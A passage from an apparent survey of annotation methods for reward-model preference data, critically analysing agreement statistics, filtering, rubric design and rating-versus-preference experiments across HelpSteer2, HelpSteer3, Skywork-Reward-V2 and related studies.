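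quadratic-weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference) / (2 × variance of the scores)

When most scores are close to 4, the variance is small and even minor differences between annotators lower kappa a lot. The published standard deviations imply a variance of roughly 1.87 for a single helpfulness score and 0.68 for a single coherence score. An average squared difference of 0.78 between annotators then gives a kappa of 0.79 for helpfulness and 0.43 for coherence, almost exactly the reported figures. Annotators' coherence scores were therefore about as close together as their helpfulness scores.

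The low kappa does mean that the coherence scores are little help in judging which of these responses was better. The attribute was more useful for the first HelpSteer, whose responses came from a weaker model and had an average coherence of 3.30. As models improve, a project may have to replace some of its attributes.

### Correctness and helpfulness

The correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.853 in HelpSteer to 0.943 in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues suggest that once nearly all responses are coherent, helpfulness depends more on factual accuracy. This is plausible, but the definitions also overlap. A response gets a 4 for correctness only if it completes the task and leaves out nothing necessary, and most people would call such a response helpful.

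Annotators also seem to have carried their errors over from one score to the other. Suppose helpfulness and correctness were the same quality under two names, but annotators made independent errors in scoring them. With a kappa of 0.79 for one annotator, the reliability of an average of three (the share of its variation that isn't error) is

3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92

Independent errors would then limit the correlation between the two averages to about 0.92, even if the two qualities were identical. The actual correlation is higher, so an annotator who was too generous about correctness was probably also too generous about helpfulness. This isn't surprising, because annotators scored both within a few minutes. A project therefore can't use one score as an independent check on the other.

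The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 in HelpSteer to 0.06 in HelpSteer2. The researchers take this as a sign that length had less influence on annotators' judgments of helpfulness, which is the aim of scoring attributes separately. However, both datasets used the same five scores, so separate scoring alone can't explain the drop. Responses also tripled in length, from about 500 characters to 1,500, which may have weakened the correlation because extra detail is less useful in a response that is already long. A better test of separate scoring would compare these annotators with a group that scored only helpfulness.

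### Overall preferences for the same pairs

HelpSteer2's annotators scored both responses, then said which one they preferred. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published these preference labels separately in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The preference scale ran from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better) and had no 0, because the researchers wanted annotators to look harder for small differences. Annotators could also mark both responses as invalid.

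The guidelines for this choice ranked four criteria: following the prompt's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. If annotators considered two responses otherwise equal, they were to prefer the shorter one.

The preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. When both responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still preferred one overall in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that preferences can capture differences that are too small for a five-point scale. The rule about shorter answers may explain some of these cases, since it gives annotators a reason to choose the same response even when they think the two are equally good.

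Forcing annotators to choose can also hide real ties. Annotators explained their preferences in writing, and in about 7.6% of the explanations they didn't say which response was better. In some of these, they said the two were equal, even though they had to pick one. Cho and colleagues' experiments suggest that training on such labels as if they were real preferences does harm.

### How the filter worked

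Three to five people gave a preference for most pairs. The researchers kept the three closest answers, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped a pair if the three answers spanned more than two points, which removed about 10% of pairs. They then excluded the 22% of the remaining pairs whose average rounded to 0. The quadratic-weighted kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw answers to 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 after the last.

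Wang and colleagues give the example of a pair with the answers −3, −1, 2 and 3. Leaving out one answer at a time gives four possible groups of three:

| Answers kept | Span |
|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2 | 5 |
| −3, −1, 3 | 6 |
| −3, 2, 3 | 6 |
| −1, 2, 3 | 4 |

The last group is the closest, but it still spans four points, so the researchers dropped the pair. This seems right, because two annotators preferred each response and most of them felt strongly.

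A fifth answer of −2 would have kept the pair in the dataset, with −3, −2 and −1 as the closest three answers and an overall preference of −2. A fifth answer of 1 would also have kept it, with 1, 2 and 3 as the closest three and an overall preference of 2. In either case, one more person would have turned an even split into a clear preference, and the kept answers would not have shown that two people disagreed.

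This is true of any pair with five valid answers. At least three of them must favor the same response, and those answers are never more than two points apart. The rule about wide disagreement can therefore remove only pairs with three or four answers.

### Agreement between random answers

Keeping the closest answers raises kappa even if annotators never look at the responses. If three annotators choose by flipping coins, kappa is 0. If five do, at least three coins must land the same way, so a project that keeps the three closest answers always keeps three identical ones, and kappa is 1.

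With four annotators, at least three coins match in 10 of the 16 possible outcomes. In the other six, the coins split two and two, and only one in three pairs of kept answers agrees. Overall agreement is 10/16 + 6/16 × 1/3 = 0.75, which gives a kappa of 0.50.

Dropping pairs has a similar effect. Three annotators who each choose at random from the six steps between −3 and 3 can give 216 combinations of answers. All three answers are within two points of each other in only 60 of these. The table gives the kappa for each case, using the squared difference between answers as the penalty for the six-step scale:

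| Random answers | What the project keeps | Share of pairs kept | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three coin flips | Everything | 100% | 0 |
| Four coin flips | The closest three answers | 100% | 0.50 |
| Five coin flips | The closest three answers | 100% | 1.00 |
| Three choices from six steps | Pairs that span two points or less | 28% | 0.83 |
| Three choices from six steps | The same, without averages that round to 0 | 25% | 0.86 |

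The last two kappas would be 0.76 and 0.77 if the calculation treated −1 and 1 as only one step apart. Either way, meaningless answers get kappas that most researchers would call strong agreement. HelpSteer2-Preference's filtered kappas of 0.843 and 0.878 are not much higher.

Its annotators did much better than chance. Their raw kappa was 0.489, and the filter removed only about 10% of their pairs, whereas it would remove 72% if the three answers were random. The raw kappa and the share of pairs removed therefore measure the quality of the annotators' work better than the filtered kappa, which is the only one of these figures that some projects publish.

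### Filtering and reward models

Filtering may still improve the data. If most annotators judge a pair correctly, an answer far from the rest is more likely to be a mistake, and removing it works much like a majority vote. Wang and colleagues tested this by training reward models with and without the filters, always leaving out pairs whose average was 0. The model trained on the filtered data scored 93.7 on RewardBench. Adding back the pairs with wide disagreement lowered the score to 92.7. Using all the answers instead of the closest three lowered it further, to 92.3.

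This is more useful evidence than a rise in kappa, because RewardBench's answers don't come from the annotators. But the total gain of 1.4 points corresponds to only about 40 of the benchmark's 2,985 comparisons. The researchers also chose the learning rate and final version of each model by RewardBench score, which makes small differences less reliable.

RewardBench also favors a filter that removes disagreement, because it marks one response in every comparison as better. On pairs like the one about the necklaces, a reward model might do better if it had learned that people disagree. The experiment doesn't measure whether filtering hurts performance on such pairs.

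### RewardBench scores by dataset

Wang and colleagues also compared HelpSteer2 with three older datasets by training a reward model on each, always starting from Meta's Llama 3 70B. HH-RLHF contains preferences that Anthropic collected in the project that did little screening of its annotators. Open Assistant contains conversations that volunteers wrote and rated.

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
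|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |

HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 pairs, while HH-RLHF has more than 160,000, so the quantity of data doesn't explain these results. HelpSteer2's advantage is especially large on Chat-Hard, where the reward model has to distinguish a very good response from a merely good one. Noisy labels should do the most damage on close pairs like these, so the result is consistent with HelpSteer2's labels being more accurate.

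But the datasets also differed in many other ways. HelpSteer2's responses came from several generations of NVIDIA models, an outside model and human writers, while all of HelpSteer's came from one model. Responses from different sources tend to differ more in quality, so annotators can rank them more accurately without being more careful. The prompts differed too, and many of HelpSteer's asked for work on a supplied text, such as a summary. This may explain why the reward model trained on it did little better than chance on safety and reasoning. On Chat-Hard, that model did about as well as the Open Assistant model and better than the one trained on HH-RLHF.

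The training also favored HelpSteer2. The researchers tuned the learning rate for it, then used the same settings for the other datasets. They also tuned the weights for combining its five attributes to work best on RewardBench itself. HH-RLHF has only one preference per pair, so it had no weights to adjust. The comparison can't show how much of HelpSteer2's lead came from having several annotators, filtering or any other single change.

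Wang and colleagues credit part of HelpSteer2's success to its attribute scores, which contain more information than a simple preference. The first HelpSteer casts doubt on this explanation, because it used the same five attributes and came last, nearly 23 points behind. When NVIDIA later compared reward models trained on ratings and on preferences for the same pairs, the best of each did about equally well.

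### HelpSteer3-Preference

For its next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA went back to collecting one overall preference per pair. The dataset covers 40,476 pairs and uses the same scale from −3 to 3. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. They needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge other languages. They could search the internet but not use language models. Because no generalists judged the same pairs, the dataset can't show whether specialists gave better labels.

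Annotators also had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words. The explanations for HelpSteer2-Preference had been longer, about four sentences on average. Wang and colleagues classified those with a language model, which labeled 61.4% as discussing correctness, 23.6% verbosity and only 5.9% style, such as how friendly a response was. They took this as a sign that annotators had followed the instruction to focus on substance. But people don't always know why they prefer something, and an annotator swayed by length might write that the longer response was more complete. Written reasons are probably more useful for finding misunderstandings, such as when an annotator calls two responses equal but chooses a label that favors one.

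The researchers again kept the three closest answers for each pair and dropped the pair if these spanned more than two points or if any annotator had called it invalid. After filtering, the quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.890, and the report gives no figure for the raw answers. Because the three answers kept for each pair are at most two points apart, kappa for a dataset with this spread of preferences couldn't have been much below 0.67.

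Wang and colleagues compare this kappa of 0.890 with 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, but the two figures seem to cover different kinds of pairs. The 0.890 includes pairs with an overall preference of 0. According to the earlier report, the kappa for HelpSteer2-Preference was 0.843 with those pairs included and 0.878 after they were removed.

Kappa was between 0.894 and 0.897 for general prompts, science and code, and 0.857 for other languages. Annotators in the multilingual group were about as close to each other as those who judged general prompts, by the formula used for coherence above, but their kappa was lower because they chose moderate preferences more often. They came from a different company, Translated, and the researchers suspect that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments. The multilingual prompts may also have been easier, which would make the responses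 more alike. A reward model that uses preference strength could learn such differences between vendors as if they were differences between responses.

By 2025 the best reward models scored above 95% on RewardBench, which left little room to compare them. The benchmark's mathematics problems were also flawed because correct and incorrect solutions presented their final answers in different formats, so a reward model could choose the right one without checking the mathematics. This makes the older reasoning scores, including those in the comparison of four datasets, harder to trust.

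The researchers therefore used RM-Bench, a newer test that compares correct responses with ones containing deliberate errors. Their reward model for English scored a short correct response higher than a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time. When the incorrect response was longer, this fell to 59.8%. A model trained only on the multilingual labels had a much smaller drop, from 84.7% to 78.3%. Specialist annotators and high agreement after filtering evidently didn't stop the English model from rewarding length. NVIDIA didn't collect separate verbosity scores for these pairs, so it's unknown whether they would have helped.

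The labels for code had the highest kappa, at 0.897, but a reward model trained only on them scored lower on RM-Bench's code problems than one trained on the science labels (65.5% compared with 68.5%). The gap is small, and a likely explanation from the researchers is that they had told annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the code worked, while the benchmark counts only whether it works.

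## Instructions and rubrics: before-and-after studies and experiments

Whether a label is an error depends on what the project asked for, and many projects don't fully specify that. A reward model trained on the code labels in HelpSteer3-Preference did poorly on a benchmark with narrower criteria, but that doesn't by itself make the labels wrong.

### Applying a standard or giving an opinion

In 2022, Röttger and colleagues distinguished prescriptive guidelines, under which annotators apply the project's standard regardless of their own views, from descriptive guidelines, under which annotators give their own views. InstructGPT's rule for trading off helpfulness against truthfulness was prescriptive, while Anthropic's decision to let annotators work out what "helpful" meant was descriptive.

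Suppose prescriptive guidelines favor the shorter of two accurate answers. A vote for the longer one is then an error, even if the annotator sincerely prefers it and would choose it again next month. If two annotators disagree, at least one has misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear, and the project should find out which. Under descriptive guidelines, both votes can be correct, and the split shows how their preferences differ. The only errors are careless answers, misreadings and slips, such as clicking on the longer answer when the annotator meant to choose the shorter one.

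The choice between prescriptive and descriptive guidelines also affects how a project should check its labels. Gold questions suit prescriptive guidelines because the standard determines the correct answers. Under descriptive guidelines, gold questions can only cover points that no careful reader would dispute, and test-retest consistency is the more useful check. A majority vote corrects mistakes, but under descriptive guidelines it also discards the minority's opinion.

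Projects get into trouble when they don't separate the researchers' standards from annotators' own judgment, for instance by telling annotators to "use your best judgment" and then removing those who disagree with the researchers. It seems more sensible to prescribe how to handle facts, safety and formatting, and to say where annotators should follow their own taste.

### From a vague criterion to a rubric item

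Annotators can apply a standard only if they can tell what it requires. "Prefer responses that are honest about uncertainty" is too vague to settle whether InstructGPT was right not to predict what a cannonball would do to a pumpkin. A more usable rubric item might look like this:

| Score | Handling of uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 2 | States well-established points plainly and marks doubtful ones as doubtful |
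| 1 | Hedges an established point or states a doubtful one as fact, but the main answer is still clear and right |
| 0 | States a doubtful main answer as fact, or hedges so much that it doesn't answer a question that has an answer |
| Edge case | If the outcome is clear in outline but not in detail, the response should commit to the outline and hedge only the detail |

A response gets a 2 if it says that the pumpkin will burst and that how far the pieces fly depends on the cannonball's speed. InstructGPT's reply gets a 0. Without the edge case, an annotator could still argue that the question has no answer because nobody knows exactly what will happen. NVIDIA and Scale AI had to settle similar cases partway through HelpSteer2.

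The new wording also sets policy by treating overconfidence and evasion as equally bad. The developer of a medical assistant might want to penalize overconfidence more. Annotators also can't learn from the rubric which points are well established, so those who don't know need a way to look it up or permission to skip the pair.

### Multimodal RewardBench's revised instructions

In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) report how annotator agreement changed when they rewrote their instructions. The benchmark tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses to a prompt that includes an image. For general prompts, such as requests for a detailed caption, three annotators marked each response as correct or incorrect and then said which was better.

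During pilot rounds, some annotators flagged points that the picture couldn't settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Some responses contained nothing false but were useless, such as "this is a photo of a person" as a detailed caption. The researchers told annotators to count omissions as well as errors, but only major ones. They also listed the kinds of error to look for: misunderstanding the image, faulty reasoning, and factual mistakes or gaps in knowledge.

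All three annotators gave the same verdict on correctness for 61% of responses before these changes and 75% afterwards. The share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. Yasunaga and colleagues don't define disagreement for comparisons. If it means that two of the three annotators preferred opposite responses, random choices among the two responses and a tie would avoid it 56% of the time.

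With two possible verdicts, the figures for correctness correspond to a rise in pairwise agreement from about 74% to 83%. If every response had a right verdict and annotators erred independently, each annotator's error rate would have fallen from about 15% to 9%.

However, the new instructions also changed the question annotators were answering, so their higher agreement doesn't mean they became better at finding mistakes. Suppose 20 of every 100 responses have only a trivial fault, and each of three annotators flags it half the time. All three will agree on about five of those 20. If the project tells them to ignore trivial faults, they can agree on all 20, and unanimity rises by 15 percentage points although nobody is reading more carefully. That is a real improvement for a project that doesn't care about trivial faults, but the labels no longer contain any information about them.

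Comparing agreement before and after a change has other weaknesses:

- The annotators may have improved with practice, or the later responses may have been easier to judge. The paper doesn't say whether the pilots used the same items or the same annotators.
- A small pilot gives an imprecise starting point. With 50 responses, the 61% would have a standard error of about seven points.
- Researchers tend to revise instructions after a disappointing round, and an unusually bad round is likely to be followed by a better one whatever they change.
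- The researchers made several changes, so we can't tell which of them helped.

A project could avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning new annotators to the old or the new instructions, having both groups label the same responses, and checking their labels against trusted answers.

The list of major errors in the final instructions mistakenly describes a reasoning error as "fully addressing the question with accurate reasoning and a consistent final answer", which is good reasoning. Annotators seem to have understood what the researchers meant, since agreement was still fairly high.

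For knowledge and mathematics questions, the expert annotators had to check the reasoning even when the final answer was right. The researchers removed about 40% of these examples because the annotators found flaws in the reasoning. Annotators who checked only the final answer would have missed these flaws.

### Guidelines and tools in Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared how three versions of an annotation task affected a reward model. The researchers, at Skywork AI, had collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, nearly all of which contained text written by language models. Fewer than 20 trained annotators checked a small part of them, and language models processed the rest.

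Before an annotator saw a pair, a language model wrote notes on it. The notes covered the type of task, whether the choice was objective, how controversial it was, and which qualities the user would want, and they included a guideline for judging that pair. For the HelpSteer2 question about generators, the guideline might be to check that the algorithm returns a generator, not a list of primes. People who reviewed the notes for 500 items rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average and agreed with 87.4% of the judgments about objectivity.

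The full protocol added rules for different kinds of tasks and for using outside tools. Annotators had to check facts with a search engine and test code by having a language model run it. They could consult language models on other questions but had to make the final decision themselves. Such checks might have caught the broken web addresses in responses that Anthropic's annotators preferred.

To test the protocol, the researchers started with a seed reward model, trained on a small initial dataset. They then added data that annotators had checked under one of the three versions, and measured the average score on a set of reward-model benchmarks:

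| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain over the seed model |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data (seed model) | 71.0 | |
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The conversation, responses, notes and guidelines | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same annotators worked on a different subset of pairs for each version, so they couldn't rely on memory. The researchers had sampled the subsets to be similar, but reward models trained on them before the experiment still differed by up to 0.6 points. The choice of pairs could therefore explain the entire 0.4-point gain from bare human labels. The notes and guidelines added another 0.7 points, barely more than the largest difference between subsets. The full protocol added a further 2.1 points, which the choice of pairs is less likely to explain.

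This is fairly good evidence that the full protocol helped, but weak evidence that written guidelines help on their own. The last step added both rules and tools, so the search engine may not account for all of the improvement. In a separate experiment on the same project, human checking raised the score by 2.3 points instead of 3.2, which suggests the size of the gain is also uncertain.

The comparison doesn't account for annotators' time. Liu and colleagues report that checking a pair took between 10 seconds and five minutes. If the full protocol takes five times as long as a bare comparison, annotators could check five times as many pairs with the bare comparison in the same time. The experiment doesn't show whether the larger set or the more carefully checked one would produce the better reward model.

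Annotators were also told to discard pairs they couldn't decide on and to prioritize objective, uncontroversial ones. Benchmarks mostly contain pairs with a definite answer, so this selection is likely to raise benchmark scores, and the gains may not extend to questions of taste.

The researchers also looked at objective and subjective pairs separately. They labeled the project's gold pairs again by several methods and compared the results with the original human labels:

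| Method | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models and people together | 87% | 77% |
| Language models and people, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

The combination of people and language models was six points better than people working without these tools on objective pairs, but only one point better on subjective ones. This makes sense because a search can show when a treaty was signed but not whether the user wanted a longer explanation.

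These figures measure agreement with the original labels, not accuracy. Those labels came from annotators who followed the full protocol, so a method that resembles the protocol has an advantage. The examples in the last row also came from the gold pairs, so the models may have learned the annotators' habits from them along with the right answers. Many of the language models in the study, such as GPT-4o, were much weaker than those available in 2026, so the 75% for models alone is probably out of date.

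Human labels did matter for the project as a whole. After eight rounds of filtering and correcting the data, a version guided by human labels reached an average score of 83.0, compared with 74.5 for a version that used only language models and a reward model.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol is more constrained than most. Annotators applied guidelines for each pair instead of giving their own preferences, which makes labels more consistent but may miss what a minority of users want. Prescriptive guidelines usually involve this trade-off. In this study, a language model wrote the first draft of the guidelines.

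### A randomized comparison of task designs

The arrangement of questions can also change people's answers, even when the definitions stay the same. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Annotation Sensitivity* by randomly assigning 917 annotators to five versions of a task. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, then judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. In each version, three annotators labeled each of the same 3,000 tweets.

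| Design | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

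Differences between the annotators are an unlikely explanation because the assignment was random. Both labels were rarest when the questions were on the same screen. Annotators could tick both boxes, but some may have ticked one and moved on. Hate speech labels were also less common when that question came second. When annotators went through the whole set twice, they labeled fewer tweets offensive on the second pass than other annotators did on the first, possibly because they were tired. The researchers didn't test these explanations.

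They then trained language models on the labels from each design and tested them on labels from all five. Balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. No design was clearly best. Since the tweets had no trusted answers, the study shows that design affects the labels but not which design makes them most accurate.

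It is also hard to say how much of the disagreement between designs was due to the designs themselves, because the study had only one group of annotators per design. For hate speech, Krippendorff's alpha between the majority labels from any two designs was only 0.48 to 0.60, but two groups using the same design would also have disagreed on many tweets.

The percentages don't apply to preference labels, since an annotator who must choose between two responses can't give fewer labels by answering "no". Question order could still affect which response they choose. Multimodal RewardBench's form asks about major errors in Response 1 before asking about Response 2. If annotators become less likely to report errors by the second question, Response 2 will have an unearned advantage. Randomizing the order of the responses prevents this bias from favoring one model, but the bias still adds noise.

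A form that asks for several attribute scores before an overall preference raises a similar problem. Annotators may choose whichever response they have already scored higher instead of comparing the pair again. Kern and colleagues recommend using several task designs within a project, so that the dataset doesn't depend on the quirks of one. For preference data, this could mean asking half the annotators for their overall choice before the attribute scores and the other half after.

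### Writing the criteria first

Some recent benchmarks fix the criterion before anyone compares the responses, to prevent disagreement about what "better" means. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this for a benchmark covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Annotators wrote several criteria for each prompt. Three annotators then judged which response was better under a given criterion, or whether the two were tied.

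This lets one pair have two opposite labels that are both correct. The short necklace answer wins under "gives a quick recommendation", and the long one wins under "explains what to consider". A reward model that receives the criterion doesn't have to average the two labels. In Skywork's early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences seemed to make reward models learn superficial patterns such as formatting. The researchers hadn't studied this enough to include it in their main results, but it is a reason to record the criterion.

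The method doesn't settle which criterion an assistant should follow when the user hasn't mentioned one. Writing good criteria is also difficult. Jin and colleagues left 23% of the examples out of the benchmark because the criteria were invalid, and then another 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted. Three doctoral students in computer science did all the annotation, so they may have shared an understanding of the criteria that a larger team would lack.

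In *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used more detailed criteria for Chinese legal tasks, such as identifying the disputed issues in a case or drafting an indictment. Annotators with legal knowledge wrote a rubric for each task from a reference answer and the relevant law. Fixed rules or a language model then scored responses from about 30 models. The researchers selected pairs with a clear difference in score, and an annotator checked each pair against the rubric. The researchers kept only the 1,331 pairs on which the annotator agreed with the automatic result.

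In a separate double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, annotators agreed with each other, and with the automatic results, about 80% of the time. The researchers take this as confirmation that the rubrics work, but no comparison group judged the same pairs without a rubric, so the study can't show how much the rubrics contributed.

Keeping only the pairs that pass an agreement check removes many errors if the mistakes are independent. Suppose the automatic scorer and the annotator are each right on 80% of pairs. They agree on 68% of all pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), and only about 6% of those have the wrong label.

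The check works less well when both judges use the same faulty rubric. Suppose the rubric misleads both of them on 10% of pairs, and each errs independently on one in nine of the rest. Each is still right 80% of the time. They agree on 82% of pairs, but about 14% of the pairs they keep have the wrong label. Agreement is higher than before, but the share of wrong labels among the kept pairs has more than doubled.

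An annotator who can see the automatic result may also be inclined to accept it. Kern and colleagues warn about this anchoring when people review labels suggested by a language model. It is safer to ask the annotator for her own choice before revealing the automatic result.

Filtering by agreement also makes a dataset easier. If both judges are right on 95% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones, and their errors are independent, the filter will keep about 91% of the easy pairs but only 52% of the hard ones. Reward models will then score higher on the benchmark than they would on the full range of pairs. The effect is probably larger for *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, because the researchers had already excluded pairs with similar scores.

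Huang and colleagues found that AI judges did better when they saw the reference answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy, for example, rose from 80.5% to 88.7%. Giving human annotators a reference answer might help them too, but these figures probably overstate the benefit. The rubrics behind the benchmark's labels were based partly on the same reference answers, so a judge that saw an answer had a hint about the rubrics' criteria.

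### Clearer rubrics for AI judges

A rubric can also be clear without capturing what its writers meant. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, studied this with a panel of five AI judges and three datasets that already had human ratings: news summaries, medical conversations, and casual conversations on various topics.

The researchers split each rubric into smaller criteria and found the ones the AI judges disagreed on most. A language model then rewrote those criteria, sometimes adding examples, without seeing any human ratings. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of criteria chosen at random from the rest. This let the researchers separate the effect of clarifying disputed criteria from the effect of rewriting any criteria.

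| Dataset | Change in agreement among AI judges (alpha) | Change in agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| Casual conversations | +0.027 | +0.005 |

Only the increase for news summaries met the standard the researchers had set in advance. Rewriting randomly chosen criteria for those summaries had little effect on agreement among the judges, so targeting the disputed criteria did matter. But rewriting the disputed criteria didn't detectably bring the judges closer to the human experts. None of the changes in agreement with people was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

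Han and Kim suggest a plausible explanation. When a criterion has two possible meanings, the model that rewrites it can choose one without information about which one the human annotators meant. The AI judges then agree on that meaning, even if it is the wrong one. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then consulting human labels or the original instructions to decide how to fix them.

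Awkward wording can also produce errors. One medical criterion was met only if the response did not ask the user for more information. Two judges wrongly passed a response that consisted entirely of questions. One of them correctly explained that the response should fail, then recorded that it had met the criterion. People might make the same mistake, so it would be safer to ask "Does the response request more information?" and use software to convert "yes" or "no" into a pass or fail.

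Clarifying rubrics may still help human annotators. The human ratings were collected before the criteria were rewritten, so the study couldn't test whether the new wording would have changed them. Human annotators can also ask what a criterion means, as OpenAI's did in their chat room. The evidence about AI judges is limited too, because three of the five judges and the model that rewrote the criteria were from Anthropic's Claude family.

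Even so, a project that clarifies a guideline by guessing what its authors meant could mislead human annotators in the same way. The rise in agreement in Multimodal RewardBench doesn't rule this out. A study with human annotators could test for it using Han and Kim's control. It would clarify the disputed criteria for one group and an equal number of undisputed criteria for another, then test both groups on pairs with trusted answers.

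## Experiments comparing overall preferences with ratings and fine-grained feedback

Even with clear criteria, annotators can report only what the form asks for. A form may ask them to choose the better response, score each quality separately, or mark every false sentence. More detailed forms collect more information about each response, but they take longer to fill in, and the developer has to work out how to combine those details into an overall judgment.

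### What each format records

Suppose a user asks for the three most common gases in Earth's atmosphere. Response 1 begins by defining an atmosphere, then lists nitrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide. Response 2 says only "Nitrogen, oxygen and argon", which is correct. The same annotator could fill in six different forms like this:

| Format | Label | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Response 2 is better | By how much, why, and whether she really had a preference |
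| Choice with strength | Response 2 is much better | Why, and whether either response is any good |
| One score per response | 1 and 4 out of 4 | Why, and differences too small for the scale |
| Scores by attribute | Correctness 2 and 4, verbosity 2 and 0 | Where the error is, and how much each attribute matters |
| Rule violations | Response 1 breaks a rule against false statements | Which response is better when neither breaks a rule |
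| Marked passages | In Response 1, the opening is irrelevant and "carbon dioxide" is false | How serious each fault is |

A five-point scale can hide a clear preference. An annotator might give two essays a 3 for leaving something out, although she much prefers the one that left out a date to the one that left out a cause. Her exact scores might be 3.4 and 2.6, which both round to 3, while two essays only 0.2 apart, at 3.4 and 3.6, would get a 3 and a 4. Such rounding is one reason HelpSteer2's annotators often preferred one of two responses they had rated equally helpful.

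Unlike preference choices, scores show whether a response is good. A pair of excellent responses and a pair of useless ones can produce the same preference label. With scores, a developer can discard every response rated below 3 before using the rest as training examples.

### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer2 to compare ratings with preferences. The same annotators had given both kinds of label for the same prompts and pairs of responses. The researchers trained every reward model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

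The models trained on ratings used regression. Each predicted a score, and the penalty was the squared difference from the annotators' score, so predicting 2.5 for a response rated 3 gave a penalty of 0.25. One model was trained on all five attributes and another on helpfulness only.

With preferences, they tried three versions of the Bradley-Terry penalty. Let d be the preferred response's score minus the other's, m the strength of the preference from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better), and σ the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). For a model that puts the preferred response ahead by 2, the penalties are:

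| Version | Formula | Slightly better (m = 1) | Much better (m = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −ln σ(d) | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Margin | −ln σ(d − m) | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Scaled | −m ln σ(d) | 0.13 | 0.38 |

The margin version pushes the model towards a wider gap for a strong preference. The scaled version makes a strong preference count three times, as if the pair appeared three times in the data. The models scored as follows on RewardBench, including its category of close conversational pairs, Chat-Hard:

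| Labels and method | Overall | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Scores for all five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Preferences, plain | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Preferences, margin | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Preferences, scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness scores, then scaled preferences | 93.7 | 85.7 |

The best model trained on ratings and the best one trained only on preferences differ by 0.3 points, or about nine comparisons, on a benchmark the researchers also used for tuning. This difference is not a reason to prefer either format.

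The evidence for using the strength of a preference is better. The scaled version beat the plain one by 1.2 points, and by 1.0 when both started from the model that had already learned helpfulness scores. In the second comparison, training on plain preferences lowered the score from 93.0 to 92.7, so adding preference labels helped only in the scaled version. The combined model's lead of 0.7 over helpfulness scores alone is small, and the extra round of training may account for some of it.

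The experiment compares what a model can learn from each kind of label. It doesn't show which question a project should ask, because the annotators answered both. They scored each response on five attributes before choosing the one they preferred, which may have made their choices more careful than a quick comparison would have been. Scoring correctness and coherence may also have helped them judge helpfulness, so the good result for helpfulness alone doesn't mean that a project can drop the other four scores from its form.

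The annotators' written reasons were less useful for training. A model that Wang and colleagues trained to write such a reason before naming the better response scored 88.1, while the same kind of model trained only to name the better response scored 90.0.

### Stated strength and agreement between annotators

The scaled penalty depends on annotators saying how strongly they prefer a response. If several people judge each pair, a project can instead infer the strength from how many agree. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, compared these two signals on MultiPref, whose annotators mark a preference as clear or slight.

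Their method sorts a few comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, then trains the reward model to reproduce this order in its score gaps. Suppose all four annotators agreed on pair X, and three out of four agreed on pair Y. If the reward model's gaps in favor of the chosen responses are x and y, the probability it assigns to the correct order is

exp(x) / (exp(x) + exp(y) + 1) × exp(y) / (exp(y) + 1)

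The 1 represents a gap of zero, which both gaps should exceed. With x = 2 and y = 0.5, the penalty (the negative logarithm of this probability) is 0.78. If the two values are swapped, it is 1.93. The plain Bradley-Terry penalty is 0.60 in both cases, because the model scores the right response higher in both pairs.

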